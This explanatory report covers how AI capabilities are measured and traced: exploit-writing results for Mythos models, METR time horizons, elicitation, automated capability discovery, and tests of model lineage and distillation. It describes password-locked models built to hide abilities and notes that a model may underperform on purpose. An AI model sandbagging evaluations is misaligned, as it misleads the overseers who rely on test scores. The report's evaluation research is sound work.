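### What directly relevant training could explain

Mythos Preview could write new exploits, not just repeat ones from its training data. Carlini and colleagues had it find and exploit flaws that nobody had known about. Cheng and colleagues also tested it on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that control funds on a blockchain. The real exploits of these contracts became public after the model's training data ended. It exploited all 12 in simulation.

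Mythos Preview may have learned individual techniques from published work. Lee and Brumley saw the models use familiar methods from their training data, much as a human researcher would. In one case, however, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and rejected as too complicated, and no public account of it existed. The model seems more likely to have combined known techniques there than to have recalled a solution.

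None of this evidence rules out the possibility that Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning included similar tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, released a week after Mythos Preview, is one reason to take that possibility seriously. Anthropic says it experimented with selectively reducing Opus 4.7's security abilities during training, even as the model's programming improved. Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 of ExploitGym's flaws, fewer than Opus 4.6. If training can lower exploit-writing ability while programming improves, it could presumably raise it too. But Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding a flaw was unusable, so its low score may partly reflect a lack of persistence.

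The results fit best with several component skills improving together, while pass-or-fail scoring made the change look more abrupt. That explains how the ability could appear quickly, but not what training improved the skills. Outsiders can't determine this without access to Anthropic's data and reinforcement-learning tasks. Someone with that access could test it directly by retraining the model without the security-related material and measuring how much of the ability remained.

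### Later models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. It improved modestly on Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos 5 at 36.7%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. The later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal security tests.

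Claude Opus 5 shows that the abilities to find and exploit security flaws can still develop unevenly. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Opus 5 for security tasks and attributes its skills to general progress. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at security tasks overall, including finding flaws, but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

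## Finding abilities nobody was looking for

Testers could measure how well Claude Mythos Preview writes exploits because they had expected models to become good at attacking software and had built tests for it. Nobody builds a test for an ability they haven't thought of, but developers can still look for such abilities by trying to get better results from a model on existing tests, having a model invent new tests, or forecasting what a larger model will do.

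### What a fixed set of tests leaves out

Benchmark developers choose the questions and scoring before they see the model. Even BIG-Bench, with its 200 or so tests, covers a tiny part of what a model might do. If a model had just 1,000 skills, there would be about 41 billion ways to combine four of them.

Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) analysed how a range of models scored on HELM, a collection of tests that includes answering questions, summarising and judging sentiment. Three underlying factors, which seemed to correspond to comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained much of the variation in scores. A few well-chosen tests might therefore show a model's general level of ability.

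But this kind of analysis can find only factors that affect the test scores it starts from. If none of the tests involves breaking into computers, a model could be average on all three factors and still be unusually good at it.

### When models pass nearly every test

A test also stops being useful once models pass nearly all of it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this with its best-known measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If difficulty depends on the logarithm of the expert's time, the curve is:

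P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert takes on the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 92% of one-hour tasks, and one with a 24-hour horizon would complete 96%. On 24-hour tasks the figures would be 33% and 50%, so the two models differ clearly only on long tasks.

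METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, describes a set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take an expert at least eight hours. METR had timed people on just 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

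Harder tasks are expensive to make. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. That estimate excludes the work of designing the tasks.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example,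 they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The rate of progress is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR updated its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimated horizons of older models went down and those of recent models went up.

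A tenfold rise in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR has also tried a measure with no pass mark. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Scores don't bunch together at 100% because a program can usually be made a little faster. But the pilot covered only one task, and it measured how much a model helps its user, not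 what the model can do alone.

### Better prompts, tools and more attempts

A model that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or the test may not have brought it out. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a prompt for translating French words could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

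*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't describe how researchers elicited them. It cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation made much more difference on some agent tasks than the model version did.

Each elicitation method was tested in separate experiments, so the gains are not directly comparable. The easiest method is to change the prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Prompts may matter less for stronger models. *GraphInstruct* (2026) tested 11 models with four prompting strategies on generating graphs, which are networks of points and connections. The choice of strategy changed the quality score by about 0.07 for the weakest models and 0.02 for the most stable ones. The test covered only this narrow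 task, and the 95% interval for the trend just included zero.

Tools and scaffolds can add far more, as the tests of agents showed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to get greater hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of more computation and more attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks. They allowed far more tokens than testers usually do and up to 999 submissions per run, and counted the best submission. The table shows the average gains in percentage points:

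| Benchmark | From a larger token budget | From repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The columns overlap, since a larger budget allows more submissions. The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. For HealthBench, the first column uses the average score and the second uses the share of runs that passed a cut-off, a measure that can exaggerate small improvements.

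Counting the best submission also overstates how well the models would do in practice, because a user may not know which answer to trust. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Telling models whether each answer was right raised the gain from repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam from 9.3 points to 25.2. An ordinary user can't provide that feedback without already knowing the answer, but an attacker gets it automatically by seeing whether an exploit works.

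A fixed token budget can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. On a set of security exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Testing with a low budget therefore tends to understate the abilities of the newest models most, and those abilities are the least known.

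### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting doesn't. To measure how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these "locked" models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. One worked solution can't teach a model mathematics, so a large improvement after so little training is good evidence that the model already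 had the ability.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from an older Llama model left the locked models well short of their hidden level on some tasks, no matter how many answers the researchers used. This is a problem when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people or models writing the examples. Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers rather than examples of them, and it recovered most of the programming ability. It did worse on competition mathematics, because the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

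Naturally hidden abilities may be harder to recover. The researchers had first trained most of these models to do the task well and then hidden the ability, which could have made it unusually easy to recover. In an experiment with tiny models, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as ones locked afterwards.

Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance whether fine-tuning will reveal an ability or teach it, since the score beforehand can be the same in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much information the weights take in. For each example, it records the loss just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the finished model's loss on the same example:

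excess description length = Σ (loss before training on example i − final loss on example i)

Suppose the loss falls from 4 bits per example to 1. If it falls after 5 examples, the model has absorbed about 15 bits, which suggests that it already had the ability. If it falls only after 500 examples, the model has absorbed about 1,500 bits, and it more likely learned the ability from the examples.

A model may also underperform on purpose, so a low score is weaker evidence about its abilities than a high one.

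### Having a model invent the tests

All these methods need someone to choose the task. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) give that job to a model, which they call the scientist. A second model, the subject, attempts the tasks, and the same model can play both roles. The search starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and repeats these steps:

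1. The scientist reads a random sample of the archive and writes a new type of task as a program. The program contains instructions for the subject, several versions of the task and a scoring method.
2. The scientist looks for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
3. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times. A program scores answers that can be checked exactly, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
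5. The task goes into the archive, as an ability if the subject consistently succeeds or a failure if it consistently fails.

Software then groups similar tasks, and the scientist writes a report on the most surprising results in each group.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, for about 10 cents per task. The tasks included logic puzzles, debugging and interpreting legal texts. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle of a kind the researchers could not find online. But when asked to reverse the words in a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "dog" in place.

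The researchers asked people recruited online to check the results. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86, where:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers the automatic scoring marked correct that people also thought were correct. Recall is the share of answers people thought were correct that the automatic scoring also marked correct. The automatic scoring was slightly too generous, and its marks matched people's judgments less often on tasks they rated very difficult. This is a serious weakness in a search for unexpected abilities, which are most likely to show up on hard tasks. People may also have misjudged some answers on those tasks.

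One of the paper's own examples shows how easily a bad task can get through. Lu and colleagues present GPT-4o's description of a solid object from three views as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But read literally, the front view is seven units tall and the side view is five, so no such object exists.

The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still as the subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were more unusual, such as inventing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. The number of tasks found therefore partly reflects the range of tasks the scientist can propose. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as the scientist found similar sets of tasks, which suggests that they would also miss similar things. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as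 scientists.

The search was far from complete, since about 20% of proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. It also covered only tasks that the subject could answer in a single text reply, so it could not have found an ability like taking over a computer network.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) builds on the same idea. It uses the difficulty of an earlier task to decide whether the next one should be a more complex version or something completely different. It still relies on a model to decide what is "interestingly new".

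METR's November tests suggest that this is a real limitation. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Usefulness to specialists is a much higher standard than clarity and validity, and a large pool of ordinary tasks may still reveal an occasional surprise. But people will have to do much of the deciding about which results matter.

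### Forecasting abilities before training

Ideally, developers would know what a model could do before training it, but even overall progress is hard to forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative. Even an accurate forecast of time horizons wouldn't identify which new tasks a model will be able to do.

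To predict performance on particular tasks, researchers can use the scores of existing models. Observational scaling laws reduce many models' scores to a few underlying abilities and relate these to the scale of training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that this method tends not to separate scale from ability, because the main factor it extracts largely tracks the number of weights. Scale is a poor substitute for ability, since LLaMA outperformed the much larger GPT-3.

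The paper's alternative treats size and ability as separate steps. Each ability rises with the number of weights N along its own curve, roughly of this form:

ability k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_k × (log N − b_k)))

The constant b_k sets the size at which the ability is half developed, and a_k sets how sharply it develops. Scores on a task depend on the abilities the task uses. This model predicted scores on new tasks better than observational scaling laws did. It still needs data on related tasks, so it can't predict an ability that no existing test measures.

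A harder case is a task on which every existing model performs at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that smaller models begin to beat chance on a task after fine-tuning on it, and used this to forecast when larger models would do so without fine-tuning.

Suppose a model needs 1 billion weights to beat chance after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2 billion after 1,000 and 4 billion after 100. If the pattern continues, a model with 8 billion weights should need only about 10 examples, few enough to fit in a prompt. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to results like these on four standard benchmarks. In some cases, they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability being tested. Larger models had already shown these abilities, so the predictions were made in hindsight.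 The method also needs training examples, so someone must already have the ability in mind.

Random seeds also limit forecasting. Zhao and colleagues found that runs that differ only in their seed can split into successes and failures, so even a perfect forecast may give only the odds. Suppose that 60% of runs score 90 on a task and 40% score 10. The average is 58, a score that no run gets, and a forecaster who predicts success will be wrong 40% of the time. Researchers can repeat small runs to estimate the odds, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once.

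### What each method can miss

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Someone who has thought of the ability | Anything outside the tests, and differences between models that pass nearly all of them |
| More tokens and attempts | A task and a way to recognise success | Abilities that appear only with other tools or further training |
| Light fine-tuning | Good examples, or a reward the model sometimes earns | Abilities beyond those of whoever writes the examples |
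| Automated Capability Discovery | A model that can invent and grade tasks | Tasks that the model finds uninteresting or can't grade, and work that takes many steps |
| Forecasts from existing models | Scores from many models on related tasks | Abilities unrelated to anything already tested |
| Fine-tuning small models | Examples of the task | Abilities nobody has in mind, and whether one particular run will succeed |

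Developers can close some of these gaps by combining the methods. For example, they could retry tasks that a model fails in an automated search, this time with tools, a large token budget and light fine-tuning. The hardest ability to catch would be one that takes many steps and that no earlier model has shown, because an automated search limited to single replies would miss it and developers would have no earlier scores to forecast it from.

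## Working out which model another was built from

Hugging Face's family trees and ModSleuth both depend on records of a model's ancestry, which can be missing or wrong. Researchers can compare the finished models instead, but a careless comparison can lead to a false accusation.

In January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that another Korean company, Upstage, had built its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by China's Zhipu AI. The evidence was the similarity between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer. KoreaTechDesk gives their cosine similarity as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's page gives 0.99. Digital Today reports that many people in the field found the argument unpersuasive.

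Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in many language models, so even unrelated models can have a high cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each vector's average changes the similarity to −1. A score like 0.99 therefore means little without a measurement of how similar unrelated models are.

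### Testing whether two models share weights

Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only a little, so the 500th unit in a layer of the child still does much the same job as the 500th unit in the parent. Units in networks that start from different random weights don't correspond in this way.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a significance test that calculates how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if they had begun with independent random weights. The order of a layer's units is arbitrary when training begins, so shuffling them in one model produces a copy that the same training could just as easily have produced. The simplest version of the test compares the original and 99 shuffled copies with the second model. If the models are unrelated, the original has only a 1% chance of being more similar to the second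 model than all the copies are.

A more sensitive version pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, choosing the pairs that give the greatest total similarity. It then checks whether the paired units have the same positions:

r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If a layer has four units and the pairing swaps only the last two, r is 0.8. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a moderate r would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The test then combines the evidence from all the layers.

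Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with probabilities too small for the computer to represent. One of the models, Llemma, was built from Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It did not link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data starting from different random weights.

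### Shuffled, pruned and merged models

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units after fine-tuning, which defeats the basic test without changing the model's outputs. In many modern transformers, however, each unit multiplies two signals together, so a shuffle has to move both signals in the same way to keep the outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test therefore pairs up the two models' units twice, once by each signal, and checks whether the pairings agree.

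This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as true probabilities would be. For related models, the results were almost zero, even after the researchers replaced individual blocks of a model with newly trained ones.

The robust test can also compare single layers. It identified which of Llama 3.1-8B's 32 layers Meta probably used to initialize the 28-layer Llama 3.2-3B. Meta also pruned each of these layers from 14,336 units to 8,192, keeping units from throughout the original layer. The test should show that a merged model is related to all its parents, since its weights are a mixture of theirs. But it can't distinguish a parent from a sibling, so it wouldn't show which of the related models were merged.

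### Reconstructing a family tree

Similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which of two models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, work out the direction from what each model has learned. Their method, TRACE, published in November, doesn't need the weights. It needs the probability that each model gives to the tokens of a chosen text, and it works as follows:

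1. Collect about 100 examples of every task that any of the models was fine-tuned on.
2. Record the average log-probability per token that each model gives to the correct answers.
3. For every ordered pair of models, subtract the possible parent's average from the possible child's, separately for each task. These differences show what the child would have learned since leaving that parent.
4. Score the pair by taking the largest difference and subtracting either the second largest or the size of the most negative one, whichever is greater.
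5. Find the tree with the highest total score.

A true parent should differ from its child on exactly one task, the one used to fine-tune the child. A grandparent should differ on two. If the supposed parent is really the child, at least one difference should be negative.

Suppose a base model R became a maths model M, which then became a translation model T. From R to M, the differences in maths and translation might be 0.5 and 0. From M to T they might be 0 and 0.4, and from R to T, 0.5 and 0.4. The scores for these three pairs are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The chain R → M → T therefore totals 0.9, while making both M and T children of R totals 0.6. The chain also gives the order of training, with maths first and translation second.

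Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The table shows how often each method named the right parent, depending on whether it used the actual training examples or new ones of the same kind:

| Method | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE-Edge, described above | 74% | 56% |
| TRACE-Set, which compares the lists of tasks each model has learned | 84% | 50% |
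| Linking the models with the most similar outputs | 62% | 51% |
| Making every model a child of the base | 32% | 32% |

TRACE works much worse on new examples because it mostly detects how closely a model has fitted particular examples, which is a poor guide to the model's general skill at the task. Outsiders seldom have the original training data, so the right-hand column is more realistic for them. Simple distances between the models' weights recovered every link, but not which model was built from the other.

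TRACE also assumes that someone has collected every model in the tree, that none was made by merging other models, and that the list of tasks is complete. Its main results assume a known base model. A public family with undocumented or deleted generations would violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Checking a claimed parent

A court or a model-sharing site may only need to check one claim. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, published a method for this in January. It needs the weights of the suspected child and the claimed parent, the weights the parent itself started from, and a set of test questions. From the three sets of weights it builds an artificial "evolution model":

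W_evolution = W_start + W_parent − W_child

This method applies the reverse of the fine-tuning change to the parent's starting weights. The idea is that the knowledge that remains in the child, together with what fine-tuning changed, should account for the parent's knowledge.

For language models, Shang and colleagues gave all three models 300 prompts on subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and collected five answers to each. One small network turns each model's answers into a vector. A second network combines the vectors of the child and the evolution model, and the method measures how similar the result is to the parent's vector. Both networks first need training on pairs whose relationship is known.

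In families of image classifiers, true parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents about 0.55, great-grandparents about 0.4 and unrelated models under 0.2. A threshold of 0.3 therefore separates related from unrelated models, and a threshold of 0.7 identifies direct parents. For language models, the method recognised 97% of true relationships in a Llama family, with false alarms in 2% of unrelated pairs, and 99% in a Qwen family, with false alarms in 1%.

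Those figures don't show how well the method distinguishes generations of language models, because Shang and colleagues used sibling models in place of grandparents. Heavy pruning reduced the method's accuracy on language models but also made the models much worse. Distillation is a more practical way to evade detection. When the researchers distilled stolen image classifiers into networks of a different design, the method identified 76% of the best students and 36% of the worst. They also argue mathematically that an unrelated model can't pass the test, but this assumes that only fine-tuning can produce changes of the right form, so the experiments are better evidence.

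### Treating next-token choices as genes

Many commercial models are available only through a paid service, so outsiders can compare only their outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They treat each prompt as a gene, the possible next tokens as variants of that gene, and the model as a population in which each variant has a certain frequency. The similarity of two models is:

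S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies with which the two models choose a given token after a given prompt, and the sums cover all prompts and tokens. The distance is −log S. Suppose that after one prompt, the first model writes "cat" 75% of the time and "dog" 25%, while the second writes each word half the time. S is then 0.89 and the distance is 0.11.

The prompts have to be moderately predictable. Every model completes "May the force be with" in the same way, so that prompt can't be used to tell models apart. Yax and colleagues used incomplete lines of mathematics or code, and found that 128 prompts with 32 samples each gave a good balance between precision and the amount of sampling required. The researchers compared the first four characters of each completion because models divide words into tokens differently.

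An algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances into a tree. Here is an invented example with four models:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

There are three ways to split four models into two pairs. Pairing A with B and C with D gives distances that add up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, while each of the other two ways gives 1.3. With four models, neighbour joining always chooses the smallest total. The branch between the two pairs is half the difference, (1.3 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.4. A's own branch is (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.7) / 2 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0.2 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for D:

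```
B --0.2-- A --0.4-- * --0.1-- C
                    |
                   0.2
                    |
                    D
```

A lies exactly where B's branch leaves the rest of the tree, as we would expect if B's developers had made it by fine-tuning A. But the distances would be the same if A descended from B. C and D might both come from an untested model at the point marked with an asterisk.

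Yax and colleagues' method exactly recovered the family tree of five models descended from Mistral 7B when it used mathematics prompts. With code prompts, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it largely grouped them by family. Chat services are harder to compare because they add hidden text to each prompt.

Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict models' scores on six benchmarks, predicting each family's scores from data on the other families. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, so the predictions accounted for about half the variation between models. The predictions could help someone choose which new models to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

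### When shared data looks like descent

In Yax and colleagues' tree, OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appeared close together. Different organisations built them separately, but the models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and the similar data led to similar next-token choices.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) try to allow for such resemblance by including control models that can't be the suspect's ancestors. They give every model the same random prompts and count how often each one's next token matches the suspect's. The test reports descent only if the claimed parent matches significantly more often than every control. Suppose the claimed parent matches on 600 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 500. The gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so the choice of prompts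 is very unlikely to explain it.

In two collections with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test identified were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The significance level limits only the errors that come from sampling prompts, so a poor choice of controls can still cause errors. If two teams independently build medical models from similar data, and all the controls are general-purpose models, the test may mistake one medical model for the other's parent. If a control descends from the claimed parent, the test may miss a real relationship.

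The test also assumes that the suspect's developer isn't trying to evade it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method for suspects that return only text, makes a similar assumption.

### Detecting distillation from a finished model

A student model may share no weights with its teacher, and Zhu and colleagues' test deliberately counts such a pair as independent. Anthropic identified distillers from their account traffic, but outsiders have only the finished model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate:

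score = earlier version's loss on the teacher's answers − student's loss on the same answers

Suppose the student's loss on teacher X's answers fell from 1.1 to 1.0 during training, and its loss on teacher Y's answers fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The student still predicts X's answers better, perhaps because X writes simply, but its predictions of Y's answers improved much more, so Y is the more likely teacher. Loss was an unreliable way to identify the teacher without the student's earlier version for comparison.

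Naming the teacher is easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. For that decision, the researchers check whether the best candidate's lead over the second exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using other models with known teachers:

| Students | Correct teacher ranked first | Distillation detected | False alarms with the true teacher removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 trained by the researchers | 19 | 13 | 0 |
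| 7 public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

All six misses in the first row were students of Llama 3.3, which doesn't write long reasoning traces and left only a faint signal. When the researchers set the threshold without using any students of the teacher being tested for, false alarms rose from 0 to 5 out of 19. An investigator facing an unfamiliar teacher should expect a false alarm rate closer to the higher figure.

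The method also failed completely on the public models when the researchers used R1's final answers without its reasoning. Commercial developers now hide their models' reasoning, so the method is least reliable for the teacher models whose use is most likely to be disputed.

Real models can have several related teachers, which makes the results harder to interpret. R1 ranked first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which came out two months after R1. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier version of QwQ ranked near the top. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the top candidates were R1 and the earlier QwQ, but this might only be because all three models learned from o1. Rawat and colleagues had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they used the much older GPT-2 XL. They treat all these results as preliminary.

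A teacher's owner can prepare for such disputes by watermarking its outputs, which means slightly favouring certain tokens in a secret pattern that a student may pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detected 96% to 100% of the students of four different teachers, but its threshold allowed false alarms for 5% of models that had not learned from the teacher, which is too many for a serious accusation. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1% and students of 24 different designs, it detected 45%, compared with 1.3% for the older method.

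### Dependencies that leave little or no trace

Few dependencies involve reused weights, so even a perfect test of weights would miss most of them. Tests for distillation can identify some of the models that wrote another model's training text. If one model wrote the text and another reworded it, Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two their method would identify.

An earlier model is even harder to detect if it only helped to filter data, as Llama did for SmolLM3. Comparing the two models' weights should show no relation, because SmolLM3 started from random weights. Checking SmolLM3's outputs for traces of Llama's writing should also fail, because Llama filtered text rather than writing it.

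A model that graded answers, as GPT-4.1-mini did for DR Tulu, may also leave no recognisable trace, because DR Tulu wrote those answers itself. If DR Tulu picked up the grader's preferred style, an output test might detect a faint resemblance, but it couldn't distinguish that from the effect of similar training data. The best evidence for both links is the developers' documents, which name the models that did the scoring.

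## Tracing an ability to its training data and internal parts

Researchers trace a model's ability by looking for the training text that produced it and the parts of the network responsible for it. Even a complete list of the earlier models and datasets used to build the model would not show which of them gave it that ability.

### Retraining without some of the data

The most direct test is to remove some training data, train the model again and see whether the ability disappears. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues did this with small GPT-2-style models in *Under the Influence* (2026). One ability they tested was distinguishing correct from incorrect uses of words such as "anymore". These words normally need a negative, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not. A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. A second model,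 trained without sentences of this kind, preferred it 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

Facts were harder to remove. For each fact that a model had learned from Wikipedia, the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of it, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. The retrained model lost 261 facts, but its accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% because it also got right some facts that the original model had missed. With Warsaw gone from much of the data, for instance, the model was less likely to give it as a wrong answer to a question about another capital.

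Every such test needs a new training run. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) needed about 250 runs to study 15 points of grammar in models with only 67 million weights. At $2 per processor-hour, repeating the pre-training of the larger Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.2 million. One run might not be enough, since runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities.

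Removing one dataset at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two datasets is enough for a model to learn an ability, the model will still learn it when only one is removed. Testing every combination would avoid this problem, but 20 datasets have about a million possible combinations.

Researchers can also add training data and test how it changes a model's abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms helps them learn from ordinary text, code and mathematics later. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of this data improve different abilities. Such experiments show how a type of data can affect a model's abilities, but they don't establish what gave an existing model the abilities it has.

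### Estimating the effect with influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. The score of a training example z for a query q, such as a question with the model's answer, is:

influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how much the loss on the training example z would change if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(q) lists the same for the query q. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update that helps the model predict the training example also makes the answer more likely.

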